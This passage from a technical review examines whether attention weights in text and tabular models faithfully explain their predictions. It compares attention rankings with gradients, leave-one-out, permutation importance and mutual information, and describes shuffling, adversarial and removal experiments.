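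Jain and Wallace do not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth either, but they reply that the two measures agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either one. On average, tau between gradients and leave-one-out was more than 0.2 higher than tau between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than tau between attention and gradients. The exception was SNLI, where leave-one-out agreed no better with gradients than with attention.

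The agreement between gradient and leave-one-out rankings counters the objection that all importance measures disagree and attention is therefore no worse than the rest. It does not prove that either ranking is right. Both methods measure how the output responds to changes in the input words, so they have more in common with each other than with a weight inside the model. For a test of causal influence, however, that shared property is an advantage.

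Noise may also lower tau, because most words in a long text have little effect on the prediction, and tau counts their arbitrary order as heavily as the order of the important words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but argue that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and the agreement in the averaging model. They concede that attention may still match the other measures for the top few words, and that nobody has established how high a correlation needs to be before attention counts as a reliable explanation.

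The diabetes notes show why this concession matters. Jain and Wallace link the better agreement on this dataset to a few words that strongly indicate the disease. But mean tau with gradients was lower for notes with the diagnosis (0.38) than for notes without it (0.47). A few words hardly affect a tau calculated over almost 2,000 words, so tau could be low even when the rankings agree well on the words a doctor would look at.

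Correlated columns in a table can make two standard rankings disagree. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* contrasts permutation importance, which shuffles a column in a fixed model, with leave-one-covariate-out, which compares models trained with and without the column. If two columns are identical and a model uses both, shuffling either one harms its predictions, but a new model trained without one of them can rely on the other. Permutation importance therefore credits both columns, while leave-one-covariate-out credits neither. The article describes this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

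A study of whether attention is faithful needs the version of feature importance that is true to the model. But leave-one-covariate-out may become a more tempting reference because foundation models do not need retraining when a feature is removed. For one such model, TabICL, it took about as long as permutation importance, compared with ten times as long for a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees).

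### When agreement rises

If mixing by the encoder is the problem, attention might still rank the vectors it receives correctly. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) tested this on the same tasks, except the CNN questions. It compared attention with the mutual information between the vector entering the attention layer and the model's output, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

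They ranked the vectors in each text by attention weight, then grouped the top-ranked vectors from all texts, the second-ranked vectors, and so on. To estimate each group's mutual information with the output, they divided the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters and used the cluster labels. They then used a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the list to check whether the groups with more attention also carried more information.

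The result depended on how the model computed its attention scores. The average tau was 0.80 for additive attention, which passes each vector through a small non-linear layer to get its score, 0.74 for a deeper version of additive attention, and 0.45 for dot-product attention. The highest average, 0.92, came from additive attention with a recurrent encoder. Jain and Wallace found weak agreement with word-level measures for this same combination, so attention may track the encoder's vectors well even when it is a poor guide to the words.

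Attention also matched mutual information less well when the weights were nearly equal. Wen and colleagues replaced the softmax with a version that tends to spread the weights further apart, and tau rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 settings. A ranking of features with weights of 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049 therefore deserves less confidence than one with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

They also checked whether the attention layer had learned this match or the encoder had produced it. When they froze the vectors and retrained only the attention layer, tau stayed the same or rose slightly. When they froze the attention weights and trained the rest of the model, tau fell on every task, by 0.07 to 1.70. So the attention layer itself seems to learn which vectors are informative.

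These results are less favorable to attention than a tau of 0.92 suggests. Each group combines vectors from the whole test set, so the score shows that top-ranked vectors are more informative in general, but it can be high even if the ranking is wrong for many individual texts. Mutual information also measures only association, so a vector can have high mutual information with the output even if later layers ignore it, for instance because another vector carries the same information.

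The low score for dot-product attention may not apply to transformers either. The classification tasks have no question to serve as a query, so Wen and colleagues replaced the dot product of query and key with a single learned linear score on those tasks. Jain and Wallace found broadly similar results for additive and dot-product attention. Wen and colleagues say that a full explanation would still have to connect the vectors to the original input.

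### Agreement in tabular transformers

*Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* reports much higher agreement for the FT-Transformer, whose attention ranking averages the summary token's weights over rows, heads and layers. The paper uses permutation importance as the reference and gives its rank correlation with attention and, for comparison, with integrated gradients on eight datasets, averaged over five runs.

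| Dataset | Features | Attention | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (house prices) | 8 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Helena (anonymized) | 27 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Jannis (anonymized) | 54 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Higgs (simulated physics) | 28 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| ALOI (images) | 128 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Year (audio features) | 90 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Covertype (forests) | 54 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Microsoft (search queries) | 136 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

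Attention averages 0.84 across the datasets, and integrated gradients averages 0.74. On five datasets their scores differ by at most 0.06, and on the other three (Higgs, Year and Microsoft) attention scores much higher. The paper concludes more cautiously that the two methods perform similarly.

This is some of the best evidence for attention rankings, because permutation importance measures the effect of changing the model's inputs. The FT-Transformer mixes information across columns, as a recurrent encoder does across words, so mixing does not always prevent the rankings from agreeing across a whole dataset.

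Averaging over a dataset can hide errors in individual rows, however. Suppose a model relies on age for women and height for men, but its attention gives more weight to height for women and age for men. With equal numbers of women and men, the averages could match permutation importance perfectly even though attention ranks the wrong column higher for every person. Jain and Wallace calculated tau separately for each text, which is a harder test and closer to what a user needs when asking about a single prediction.

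How closely attention agrees with another ranking also depends on which ranking is used as the reference. On the Year dataset, integrated gradients and permutation importance correlate at only 0.50, so attention cannot match both closely. The paper notes that attention and integrated gradients can score similarly against permutation importance and still rank features differently.

### Judging a ranking by how well another model does with it

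Škrlj and colleagues evaluated the attention layer they placed on raw columns in two ways. They first compared its three rankings with three established ones:

- ReliefF favors features whose values differ between similar rows of different classes.
- Mutual information scores how much each feature, taken alone, reveals about the class.
- Genie3 takes its scores from the decision trees in a random forest.

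They measured overlap with a fuzzy version of the Jaccard index that takes the sizes of the scores into account, so near-ties at the cut-off affect the result less. They calculated it for top lists of every length and summarized the results by the area under the curve. The average over all rows ($R$) and the average over correctly classified rows ($R^c$) gave very similar rankings. The ranking from the diagonal of the weight matrix ($R^G$) most resembled that of the random forest. Overall, the attention rankings were closest to one another and to ReliefF, while ReliefF and the random forest differed.

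ReliefF and mutual information depend only on the data, and the random forest scores describe a different model. If attention rankings agree with these three, that suggests attention picks out features related to the class, but the network may not have used those features.

In the other evaluation, Škrlj and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the top *n* features from each ranking, for many values of *n*, and compared its F1 score with the score from using all features. They computed the rankings on training data and tested the classifier on held-out rows. Attention did well on biological datasets with many features. On a leukemia dataset with 7,070 gene features, it beat every other ranking by more than 15%. It was competitive on handwritten digits and chess endgames but did worse on a small dataset about biodegradable compounds. ReliefF was best on speech recordings from a Parkinson's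 study and on Madelon, a synthetic benchmark for feature selection.

Škrlj and colleagues suggest that attention did worse on smaller datasets because the network had too little data to learn from. The leukemia result does not fit this explanation well, because that dataset has only 77 rows, the fewest in the study. They also used one head and the same settings for every dataset, so tuning the network might make attention's results better or worse.

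This evaluation tests feature selection. A ranking scores well if its top features help a logistic regression predict, whether or not the attention network relied on them. A faithful ranking, which puts the features the network relied on at the top, can therefore score poorly. For example, if the network predicts from a combination of two columns that are uninformative on their own, a faithful ranking puts both at the top. They don't help a logistic regression, because it adds up the separate effects of each column. A faithful ranking also scores poorly if the network has learned to rely on a useless column, because it ranks that column highly.

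*A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) applies a similar test to the attention maps of tabular transformers, using neural networks as the downstream models. The test is therefore no longer restricted to separate effects, but it still measures how useful the selected features are for another model.

Škrlj and colleagues also generated a dataset with 100 features, 50 of them relevant. They report that the relevant features received more attention in rows of the positive class than in rows of the negative class, and take this as a sign that attention may detect the signal. But they plotted attention only for the relevant features, so readers can't tell whether attention ranked them above the irrelevant ones.

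### Experiments with people

Other studies test whether people find the highlighted features helpful. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people from a university psychology participant pool and randomly assigned them to nine groups. All participants saw predictions by VGG-16, an image network, on photographs of birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, with a different method for each group, and the ninth saw none.

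Participants then predicted when the network would be right or wrong. Akula and Zhu call the share of correct predictions that a person anticipated "justified positive trust", and the share of errors anticipated "justified negative trust". They combine the two into a measure of reliance. Five of the methods produced heat-maps of important image regions, and none of the groups shown these heat-maps did significantly better than the group without explanations. Two other methods helped. One showed how much a concept such as stripes mattered to the prediction, and the other showed what change to the image would have changed the prediction.

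Participants also rated the heat-maps as less useful than the three alternatives. On a scale from 0 to 9, the heat-maps scored between 1.5 and 2.1, and the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4. In a further test, people compared three networks of different quality, and the heat-maps did not help them judge which was more reliable. Ratings of confidence, understandability and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

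Despite its title, Akula and Zhu's study did not test maps made from attention weights. Its image classifier, VGG-16, has no attention layer. The five heat-maps they call "attention based explanations" came from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and SmoothGrad, which use the network's internal activations, its gradients or changes to the image. Their results suggest that maps of important regions may not help people anticipate an image classifier's mistakes, which could also apply to maps made from attention weights.

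Bhan and colleagues tested an attention-based method, CLS-A, which takes the summary token's attention to each word in the last layer of DistilBERT, a small transformer, and averages it over the heads. They asked 100 employees of a data science consulting firm to label 100 texts each. Fifty people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, 25 sorted texts about films into horror and comedy, and 25 sorted texts about films into action and drama. Blue shading highlighted words in each text according to CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random scores. Bhan and colleagues reasoned that a good explanation should help people answer faster and more accurately.

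| Task | Measure | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Seconds | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| | Correct | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Horror or comedy | Seconds | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| | Correct | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| Action or drama | Seconds | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| | Correct | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |

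CLS-A did about as well as LIME and SHAP and takes far less computation. Compared with random shading, CLS-A made people 0.7 seconds faster per text on sentiment and 1.4 seconds faster on action and drama, but 0.3 seconds slower on horror and comedy. It also raised their accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. None of the methods helped much, and on action and drama people were less accurate with SHAP than with random shading.

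The experiment measures plausibility, because shading helps people most when it falls on words they associate with the right answer. Suppose a classifier recognizes horror films by the name of a studio that makes many of them. A faithful explanation would highlight the studio, which may mean nothing to the reader. Highlighting "haunted" would speed the reader up, even though the classifier didn't rely on that word. Bhan and colleagues also used only texts that the model had classified correctly. This leaves out the model's mistakes, where the words it relies on are most likely to differ from those a person would use, and where a faithful explanation would be most useful.

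Jain and Wallace mention a 2016 study by Pappas and Popescu-Belis in which a model's attention correlated with human attention, and the correlation was fairly strong where people agreed on the explanation. Agreement between model and human attention is useful for helping annotators work faster, but as evidence of faithfulness it has the same weakness as agreement with experts on electrocardiogram leads. Disagreement isn't clear evidence against faithfulness either, since attention to a strange word may accurately reflect something strange the model has learned.

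## Changing the attention weights of a text classifier

Comparing rankings shows whether attention agrees with another measure, but not how the weights affect the prediction. A more direct test is to change only the weights and see whether the prediction changes. Three papers from 2019 used this kind of test and reached different conclusions. They mainly studied small text classifiers in which an attention layer pools the vectors from a recurrent encoder and a final layer turns the result into class probabilities.

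### Shuffled weights

Jain and Wallace found weak correlations between attention and other measures of importance, and they also ran two experiments on the weights themselves. In the first, they kept a trained model's encoder vectors for a text fixed and randomly shuffled the attention weights among the words. They did this 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the prediction, measured by total variation distance. With two classes, this distance equals the change in the probability of either class.

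When one word has most of the attention, shuffling the weights nearly always gives that large weight to a different word. Yet in many such texts, the prediction hardly changed. For example, the model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006, even though the word "waste" stood out in the attention heat-map and a reader would naturally take it as the reason for the negative rating.

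For notes from patients with diabetes, however, shuffling the weights changed the predictions a lot, probably because it moved attention away from the few telltale words. Jain and Wallace call this result an exception.

### Very different weights with the same prediction

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For each text, an optimizer looked for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the original weights $\alpha$:

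$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\bigl(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\alpha)\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

TVD is the total variation distance between the two predictions. Jain and Wallace set the limit $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between two sets of weights by comparing each with their average $m$:

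$$\mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \tilde\alpha_i\ln\frac{\tilde\alpha_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when the sets are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when no word has weight in both. Changing the weights on three words from (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) to (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) gives a divergence of 0.46.

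For many texts, the search found weights that diverged from the original ones by close to the maximum. Texts with one dominant word were only slightly harder to manipulate than the rest. Every dataset had cases where the model put a high weight on one word but very different weights gave the same output. Notes from patients with diabetes were again the exception: their divergences were low, while those for notes from patients without diabetes were high.

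In the film review, the alternative weights emphasized "was" instead of "waste", and the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible", so highlighting either one to explain the prediction is misleading. More generally, they conclude that nobody can say a model made a prediction because it attended to the inputs in a particular way. They caution that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

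### Removing the inputs with the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently used a test that is easier for attention weights to pass than Jain and Wallace's. They checked whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. This is the operation in the removal formula for a single attention layer.

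They trained 24 models, using six designs on each of four datasets. The models for one dataset sort Yahoo questions into ten topics, and those for the other three predict ratings of films (ten classes), Amazon products (five classes) and Yelp businesses (five classes). Half of the models apply their final attention layer to sentences, and half apply it directly to words. Each model has a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder (which mixes each word only with its close neighbors) or no encoder.

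In the first test, Serrano and Smith removed the input with the highest weight and, separately, another input chosen at random. For the recurrent models with attention over sentences, the table shows the percentage of test texts in which each removal changed the predicted class.

| Dataset | Only the top sentence | Only the random sentence | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
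| Film ratings | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon ratings | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp ratings | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

The top sentence had the larger effect on the class probabilities more often than a random one did, so the weights carry some information about influence. When the random sentence had the larger effect, the two weights were usually close. But removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, even though the average text has only 4 to 16 sentences. Serrano and Smith suggest that documents often repeat their evidence, so no single sentence is needed. If so, the unchanged decision is not evidence against attention, because no ranking could have found a single sentence whose removal would change it.

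Comparing the attention ranking with other rankings avoids this problem. Serrano and Smith also ranked inputs by the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. In a model with a single output, the gradient is proportional to the input's contribution $s_i$, so the product ranks inputs by $a_i s_i$. For the models with attention over words, the next table gives the percentage of texts in which removing the first-ranked word vector changed the decision.

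| Encoder | Ranking | Yahoo | Films | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 9.3 | 14.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| | Attention × gradient | 13.8 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Convolutional | Attention | 7.2 | 17.5 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| | Attention × gradient | 20.4 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 21.7 |
| None | Attention | 6.5 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 15.5 |
| | Attention × gradient | 21.2 | 36.8 | 39.7 | 28.6 |

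With the convolutional encoder, the two rankings differ by 27 percentage points on Amazon reviews. Redundant evidence cannot explain this difference, because in at least 27% of the reviews one vector could change the decision on its own, but a different vector had the highest attention weight.

Serrano and Smith then removed inputs from the top of each ranking downward until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In ten of them, it needed fewer in more than half of the texts. The gradient ranking's advantage comes mostly from texts that need several removals, since removing its top input alone changed the decision less often than removing attention's top input in 14 of the 24 models.

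Every ranking often required removing a large share of the inputs. In the recurrent models with attention over words, this could mean hundreds of words, far too many to serve as an explanation. Without an encoder, far fewer removals were needed, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better, although the product of the two was still often more efficient. The encoder therefore makes attention harder to interpret, as it did in Jain and Wallace's correlations.

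Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". Their results rule out using the highest weights to find the smallest set of inputs that a decision depends on, at least in these models. They did not test self-attention or models with several attention heads.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but made two objections to the experiments with altered weights.

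Wiegreffe and Pinter first object that attention weights are not independent of the rest of the model. An attention layer computes them from the encoder's vectors, and training adjusts the layer, the encoder and the classifier together. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text, without finding any settings of the attention layer that would produce the new ones. There may be no single model that produces the alternative weights for all the texts, so they do not accept these weights as an equally good explanation.

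The search also had many possible sets of weights to choose from. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a binary classifier turns the 179 weights of an average film review into a single number. The new weights only have to sum to 1 and give the same output, so they can change in 177 independent directions. Confident predictions allow even more variation. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6 before the final layer converts it, and any score below −3.9 keeps the probability within 0.01 of the original. At a probability of 0.5, the score must stay between −0.04 and 0.04. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that shuffling the weights had considerably more effect on questions about CNN articles, the task with the most open-ended output.

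This objection is strong against the claim that the alternative weights explain the prediction equally well, but weaker against the shuffling experiment. A test of causal influence can validly put a component in a state it would never reach by itself, as ablation does. If shuffling a trained model's attention weights barely affects the output, then the output barely depends on which word has which weight, even if no model would have produced the shuffled weights.

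Their other objection is that attention may provide one explanation of a prediction without providing the only one, so finding another explanation does not make the first one false.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

The strength of this second objection depends on why different weights give the same prediction. In an invented review of 51 words, "waste" has a weight of 0.9 and every other word has 0.002. If "waste" contributes −5.1 before weighting and the other words contribute nothing, the score is 0.9 × −5.1, or about −4.6, and the probability of a positive review is 0.01. Moving the large weight to another word then brings the score close to 0 and the probability close to 0.5. If the review also contained "terrible", with the same contribution as "waste", the large weight could move there and leave the prediction almost unchanged. Either word would then be enough to explain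 the prediction, so highlighting only one would be incomplete but not wrong.

Now suppose that every word contributes −4.6, because the encoder has put the overall classification into every word's vector. The probability is then 0.01 whatever the attention weights are, so the weight on "waste" is not even one of several good explanations of the prediction.

Shuffling the weights can distinguish these cases, because in the first most shuffles would give the large weight to a neutral word and change the prediction, while in the second no shuffle would change it. The film review, with its median change of 0.006, looks much more like the second case. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about uniqueness is therefore a stronger objection to the search for alternative weights than to the shuffling.

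Jain and Wallace say that if a prediction has several possible explanations, a model should highlight all of them, though they accept that others may be content with one sufficient explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter think this depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants a plausible rationale has no reason to require that it be the only one. But they agree that for a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, it is a problem if one model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, and they designed a stricter test of whether this happens.

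### Four tests of the whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent models for binary classification, using Jain and Wallace's datasets. In slides for a talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter connect the tests to three conditions for faithful attention: the model needs attention to perform well, the attention is hard to manipulate, and the weights work out of context.

The simplest test in "Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) trains the model with equal weights on all words. If this model does as well as one with learned attention, they see no point in interpreting the learned weights. The table gives F1 scores.

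| Dataset | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| Business or world news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the last three datasets, attention made almost no difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they dropped the two news datasets from the later tests. But a model trained with attention may still rely on it, even if a different model does about as well without it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained similar models with learned attention and then gave all words equal weight. The F1 score for the hockey and baseball posts fell by 9.8 points with additive attention and by 35.2 with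 dot-product attention.

The second test measures how much attention varies when nobody tries to manipulate it. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on film-review sentences but varied widely on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable. An attention ranking from one training run may therefore not hold for the next. This variation does not show that any one model's weights are unfaithful, because the eight models may rely on different words.

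For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the trained recurrent model and imposed them on a simpler one. The simpler model processes each word without information about its neighbors and averages the results using the imposed weights. If the weights highlight words that are informative by themselves, they should improve the simpler model's predictions. The table shows its F1 score with different weights.

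| Weights imposed on the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From an adversarially trained model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple model performed better with the recurrent model's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the recurrent model's weights are not arbitrary. It does not show that the recurrent model depends on the words with high weights, since the test never changes anything in that model. The weights may mark words that are associated with the label in the data, which is closer to what a feature-selection test measures.

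### Training a model to attend elsewhere

The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test, which answers Wiegreffe and Pinter's own complaint about alternative weights that no model produces. They trained a complete second model to copy the first model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. For each text, training minimizes:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

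The subscript *b* marks the original (base) model and *a* the adversary. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two sets of weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention that differs from the original model's. The table compares the original model's F1 score with those of the best adversary whose average JSD exceeded 0.4 and the run whose attention diverged most. The divergence is in brackets.

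| Dataset | Original model | Best adversary above 0.4 | Most divergent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 (0.409) | 0.643 (0.693) |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 (0.481) | 0.872 (0.693) |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 (0.514) | 0.811 (0.653) |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 (0.405) | 0.885 (0.691) |

These results partly support Jain and Wallace. On every dataset, a properly trained model could attend to substantially different words and predict about as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede this and say that anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation should be cautious. But training a complete model could not change the weights as much, while keeping predictions similar, as searching for new weights for each text separately. On diabetes and anemia, the adversarial models whose weights differed most from the original model's predicted worse than models with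 equal weights. In one positive review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the earlier search could put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversarial model still gave several words weights above 0.1.

The simple model also usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On film reviews, it had an F1 score of 0.700 with these weights, well below the 0.863 it had with equal weights, although the adversary itself scored 0.905 at the same $\lambda$. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that ordinary training finds something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily replace. Anemia was an exception, where the simple model scored 0.932 with the adversary's weights and 0.931 with the original ones, but the adversary had diverged less there.

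The adversary's weights may still describe the adversary accurately. Its encoder can move information from "brilliant" to the vector at "by", and its attention layer can then rely on that vector. The simple model has no such encoder, so a high weight on "by" doesn't help it. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues trained adversaries in a similar way and found that attention still tracked the vectors with the most information about the output.

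Tutek and Šnajder also ran the adversarial test but were reluctant to draw many conclusions from it. The adversary copies the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. A large difference in attention is also ambiguous unless the relevant words are known, because the new weights may fall on other relevant words or on irrelevant ones. Tutek and Šnajder cite work by Pruthi and colleagues in which training moved attention away from chosen words without reducing accuracy, so a model can give little weight to a feature that it still uses.

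### Why shuffling changed so little

Tutek and Šnajder also found a likely reason why shuffling had little effect. They passed each word's vector through the final layer on its own, as if that word had all the attention. In an ordinary recurrent model, most words in an example sentence, including those with no bearing on its sentiment, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. This is close to the second case above, where every word makes the same contribution and the weights cannot affect the prediction.

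The encoder had spread the answer over all the positions, and nothing in the training objective discouraged this. Tutek and Šnajder therefore added a penalty for letting a word's encoder vector $h_t$ drift away from its original embedding $e_t$, averaged over the $T$ words of a text:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t-e_t\rVert^2$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares ordinary models with penalized ones, all using additive attention. "Shuffling loss" is the number of points F1 falls after shuffling the weights. "Single-word probability" is the average probability computed from one word's vector alone, where 0.5 is neutral.

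| Dataset | F1, ordinary / penalized | Shuffling loss, ordinary / penalized | Single-word probability, ordinary / penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 84.2 / 83.5 | 5.0 / 18.0 | 0.712 / 0.586 |
| Business or world news | 95.9 / 95.0 | 3.9 / 14.6 | 0.887 / 0.615 |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 / 91.4 | 14.1 / 43.2 | 0.811 / 0.577 |
| Film reviews | 88.3 / 87.1 | 13.4 / 43.3 | 0.625 / 0.533 |
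| Anemia | 92.4 / 91.3 | 22.4 / 27.6 | 0.568 / 0.531 |

The penalty lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. A second method, which also trained the model to fill in masked words, had a similar effect on most datasets. In the adversarial test, models trained this way had to change their predictions more to reach the same divergence in attention, except for one outlier on the diabetes notes.

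The attention weights mattered less in deeper encoders. On film reviews, shuffling them lowered the ordinary model's score by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary, but the results suggest that the problem grows as more layers mix information between words.

Attention can explain predictions only if they depend on the weights, but this dependence isn't enough. A prediction can change a lot when the weights are shuffled even if the ranking is wrong, because an input's effect depends on its contribution as well as its weight. Tutek and Šnajder define faithful attention as attention that falls on words a human reader would judge relevant, but this is a definition of plausibility. They don't claim to have solved the problem, and they ask for tests on datasets where people have marked the relevant words.

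### One text or two

The 2019 experiments on altered weights relied heavily on tasks with a single input text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, repeated them on a wider range of tasks. They trained some models with equal weights throughout, and in others replaced or shuffled the learned weights only at test time. The table gives accuracy and its change in percentage points, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation).

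| Task | Learned weights | Equal in training and test | Equal in test only | Shuffled in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Business or world news | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| The same, with more varied texts (MultiNLI) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
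| Questions about CNN articles | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| Translation of image captions | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

Altering the weights barely reduced performance in the first four tasks but greatly reduced it in the others. Vashishth and colleagues attribute this difference to the information the attention layer uses. When the input is one text, the layer scores each vector using only that vector, so it acts like a gate. When there are two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it depends on the words produced so far. They conclude that attention explains predictions in two-text tasks and translation, but not in single-text tasks.

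The size of the drop in accuracy has a simpler explanation, however. In the models for pairs of texts, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first text's vectors, so the second text can affect the answer only by changing the weights. With equal weights, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another without any information about the second text, and its accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would give. This proves that the weights carry essential information, but not that a word with twice the weight matters twice as much, or even that it matters more.

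Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. With the original weights, the annotators usually said they were, for both film reviews and bAbI questions. Shuffling the weights reduced accuracy from 91% to 84% for the reviews, but from 98% to 24% for the questions. High weights on relevant words are therefore not evidence that a model depends on its weights.

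### Altered attention in transformers

Self-attention is more sensitive to such changes. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer, first in one layer, then in two, and so on. Performance fell substantially, even on tasks with a single input text. They argue that self-attention is not a gate, because each weight depends on two positions. Errors probably also accumulate, since each shuffled layer passes altered vectors to the next.

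More recent experiments change selected weights instead of scrambling whole layers. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) studied multiple-choice prompts for language models that can attend only to earlier text. When the context came before the answer options, blocking attention from the options to the context lowered accuracy by an average of 26.8%. When the context came last, the options could not attend to it, and repeating them after the context raised accuracy by an average of 8.2%. These results show that attention from the options to the context matters, but the test blocks it for all the context words at once, so it does not rank them.

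Changing a few attention weights can be enough to alter a model's answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) first located the few heads in GPT-2 most active in recalling facts. It then multiplied just two of the model's 33,264 attention values by a constant, which strengthened factual recall enough for it to prevail over a competing mechanism in 50% of cases. In the larger model Pythia, the same result required changing three of 270,848 values. Changing two or three weights would hardly affect a ranking averaged over all heads.

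*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) takes its replacement weights from another run of the same model instead of inventing them. The experiments copy the output of an early attention layer from a run on a persuasive prompt into a run on an anonymized version, then record the resulting attention patterns in a few later "decision heads". Replaying only those patterns in an untouched run reproduced a substantial part of the effect on the answer. Copying the early output while holding the decision heads' patterns fixed removed a substantial part of it. Because the model itself computed the patterns, Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights applies much less here. The experiments show that the patterns of particular heads influence the answer, but they do not test whether the tokens with the largest weights in those patterns had the largest effects.

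## Tests on synthetic data with known relevant features

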